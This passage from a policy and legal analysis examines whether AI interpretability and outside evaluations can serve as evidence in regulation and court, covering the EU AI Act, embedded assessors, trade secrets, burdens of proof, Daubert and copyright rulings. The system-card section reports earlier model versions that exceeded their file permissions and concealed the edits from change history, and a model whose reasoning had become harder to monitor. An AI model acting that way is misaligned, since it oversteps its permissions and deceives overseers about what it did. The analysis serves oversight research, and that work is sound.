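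The companies may also have a legal defence. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. If the courts agreed, better evidence about the agents would not help the Commission.

Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like compute use and evaluation results.

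### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit than the Act about access to a model's internals. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code's rules. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code's examples of adequate access for evaluators include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

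These are only examples, and a developer could argue that a particular evaluation requires less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. It reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous.

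*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares black-box testing to biology without a microscope. The comparison is apt only if the tools for looking inside a model work well. In the AuditBench experiments, the most successful tools did not need internal access, so an evaluator given a model's activations might learn less from them than from better prompts. Access to a version with fewer safeguards could be more valuable, since it would reveal abilities that safeguards block in the public version.

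### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside assessors now have much wider access than the Code describes. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

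In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its work could provide outside evidence about the internals of OpenAI's models.

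Access to people and records may be the most useful part of these arrangements for checking compliance. An assessor with employee-like access could look for an experiment omitted from the company's report, or ask an engineer why a job marked as safety research was training a new coding model. However, neither company set up its arrangement to certify compliance with the law, and the company's agreement limits what an assessor can investigate.

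Bank examiners work for public authorities that can compel a bank to cooperate, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Such voluntary access can vary. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but that its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators a few days later. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would give the access a public basis.

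Redactions could make an interpretability finding hard to use as evidence. Suppose an assessor reports that a probe detected deception, and the company redacts the probe's training examples because they reveal how the model works. A reader could not tell whether the probe also responds to harmless behaviour.

The AI Office is still deciding what it wants from embedded assessors. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. The call asks whether assessors should see training data and internal deployment logs, on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report, and whether a report should say whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

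The Office might also want to appoint these assessors as its own experts. It would then have to weigh their recent agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI, even if the evaluation concerned a third company.

### Internal analysis in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes earlier versions of the model that occasionally took prohibited actions and seemed to conceal them. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the files' change history.

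The model's answers and written reasoning did not always show whether it knew it was being deceptive. Anthropic's researchers examined its activations during these episodes and found active features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. They concluded that the earlier versions had been aware that their actions were deceptive.

This was a judgement about safety, not legal compliance. A similar finding could become legally relevant, since California's SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents in which a model deceives them. But Anthropic chose the episodes, tools and feature labels, and did not have to convince anyone who doubted the result. A court would want to know how often the same features are active when a model edits files honestly.

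Developers may depend more on evidence from a model's internals if its written reasoning becomes less informative. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

### Trade secrets and the right to reply

Weights are valuable partly because competitors do not have them, and EU law protects such information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This protection mainly restricts who outside the Commission can check the Commission's evidence. It doesn't prevent the Commission from examining a model.

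Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Only a few named outside lawyers and experts can see the full file, and they cannot share its contents with the developer. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

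Suppose the Commission tests a probe on models from three companies, then uses it to accuse a fourth. The accused company would want to check the earlier test results for false alarms, but those results might reveal how the other companies' models work. Its outside expert could perhaps examine the results under the disclosure terms, but could not discuss them with the company's engineers, who might be best placed to explain a misleading result.

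Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines how to protect both the owner's model and the evaluator's tests, including through cryptography and secure hardware. If the Commission relied on secret test inputs to prove a violation, the developer would have a strong argument for seeing them. The restricted file might offer a compromise, because an outside expert could repeat the test without revealing the inputs to the developer.

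### Vague legal terms

Even a precise measurement may not settle a vague legal question. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is enforcing the Act partly according to developers' own definitions of safety and compliance. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task.

Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails the rest. Under OpenAI's rule it scores 80%, but a developer that counted only completed tasks would report 30%. If the law prohibited scores above 50%, the model would break it only under OpenAI's rule. Interpretability might help show whether the model could have done the tasks it refused, but legislators or regulators would still have to decide which scoring rule applies.

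Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Developers would have to record what they chose and why, which would let the Office compare their choices. The Office would not have to set the right answer in advance.

Researchers might label an internal feature "deception" because texts about lying activate it, but a law on deceptive conduct may require an attempt to mislead a particular person about a particular fact. An expert could therefore truthfully testify that the feature was active without showing that the model did what the law prohibits.

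### Who has to prove what

To fine a developer under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must prove the violation and show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence depends on what the developer's staff knew and what precautions they took, so the Commission would need emails, test reports or witnesses as well as evidence about the model.

Sometimes the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU's systemic-risk presumption does for models above the compute threshold. In France, senators introduced a bill in December 2025 that would create a similar presumption in copyright cases. If some evidence made it likely that a developer had used a protected work, the court would presume that it had unless the developer proved otherwise. A membership inference test too unreliable to prove a violation could then be enough to shift the burden, and the developer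 would need complete training records to rebut the presumption.

The standard of proof matters as well. In most US civil cases, a claimant has to show that its account is more likely than not. Take again the test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers. A positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by 18:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (0.90 ÷ 0.05)

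If other evidence suggests a 10% chance that the developer broke the rule, the odds are 1 to 9. The positive result changes them to 18 to 9, a probability of about 67%, which would meet the civil standard. With the earlier starting chance of 1 in 50, the same result gave a probability of only 27%. For the probability to reach 95%, the other evidence would already have to make a violation slightly more likely than not.

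Courts do not normally calculate guilt this way, and the formula assumes that the test's errors are unrelated to the other evidence. Still, it suggests that interpretability would be more useful for supporting a whistleblower's account than for proving a case on its own.

### Applying the Daubert standard

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said the judge can consider whether the expert's method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. The list is flexible, and a method can fail on one point and still be admissible. The party that calls the expert must show that the evidence is more likely than not to be reliable.

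Suppose Congress has banned fine-tuning on viral gene sequences. The government's expert applies the Activation Difference Lens to a developer's model, finds words such as "genome" and "virus", and wants to tell the jury that the developer broke the law.

The method would do well on testability because other researchers can train models on known data and check whether the method identifies the subject of that data, as Minder and colleagues did with 33 models. The defence could reply that none of those tests distinguished prohibited viral sequences from permitted ones. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

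The error rate would be a bigger problem. Minder and colleagues' agent achieved a 91% detection rate, but the defence would ask how often the method points to dangerous viruses when a developer has trained only on permitted biology, such as vaccine research. Nobody has measured this. The expert could train 60 similar models on permitted data and run the same test on each. If the test flagged none of them, the expert could say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate for models of that kind was below about 5%.

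The expert would have few standards to cite because the field has no agreed protocol. A circuit would be harder to defend than an activation difference, since reasonable analysts usually reached different conclusions in Mahale's experiment. One of the seven published scoring formulas in the plan also failed to run on the software's own standard task.

General acceptance would depend on how much the expert claimed. Many researchers would accept that a difference in activations can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning, but far fewer would accept that it identifies a particular dataset. A judge might therefore let the expert testify that the changes were consistent with training on virology, but exclude the claim that the developer had used banned sequences.

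The basic version of Zhu and colleagues' lineage test would have a better chance, because it has an exact false-alarm rate and does not depend on interpreting a feature.

State courts may apply a different test. California and New York, the two states furthest along with frontier-AI laws, both ask whether the relevant scientists generally accept a new scientific technique, so disagreement among interpretability researchers could be especially damaging there. EU judges have no equivalent of *Daubert* and weigh evidence more freely.

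### Two rulings on what a model contains

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London considered whether a trained model contained copies of protected works. They reached different conclusions, and neither court relied on an interpretability analysis of individual features or circuits.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to short prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts but reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole.

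On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' answers and found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance. The court concluded that the models contained copies, even though the text existed only as values spread across their parameters. It did not have to identify which weights held a song, because anyone could retrieve the lyrics with a simple request. The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

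The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image model made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" of its photographs into the UK by making the model available there. On 4 November the High Court rejected this claim. The judge relied on technical evidence about how such models learn and found that training on the photographs had altered the model's weights without leaving copies in them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

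The two rulings applied different laws to different evidence. In Munich, the models had output the works in question. Getty argued that Stability had made its model by copying photographs, and that this was enough for its claim even if the finished weights did not store them. A general account of how image models work also may not hold for every picture. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues focused on pictures that appeared many times in the dataset, generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, and recovered about 100 near-copies of training images.

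Getty had more success with its trade mark claims. The evidence again came from the model's outputs. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with recognisable Getty or iStock watermarks, and the judge found limited infringement on that basis.

Getty had also claimed that Stability infringed its copyright by training the model, but dropped this claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. The weights would have been the same wherever the model was trained, so inspecting them could not have shown where that was.

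Litigants can sometimes get the training records directly. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* and other newspapers used computers that OpenAI had set up for the purpose to search its training data for their articles. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that they had already spent more than 150 hours on the search.
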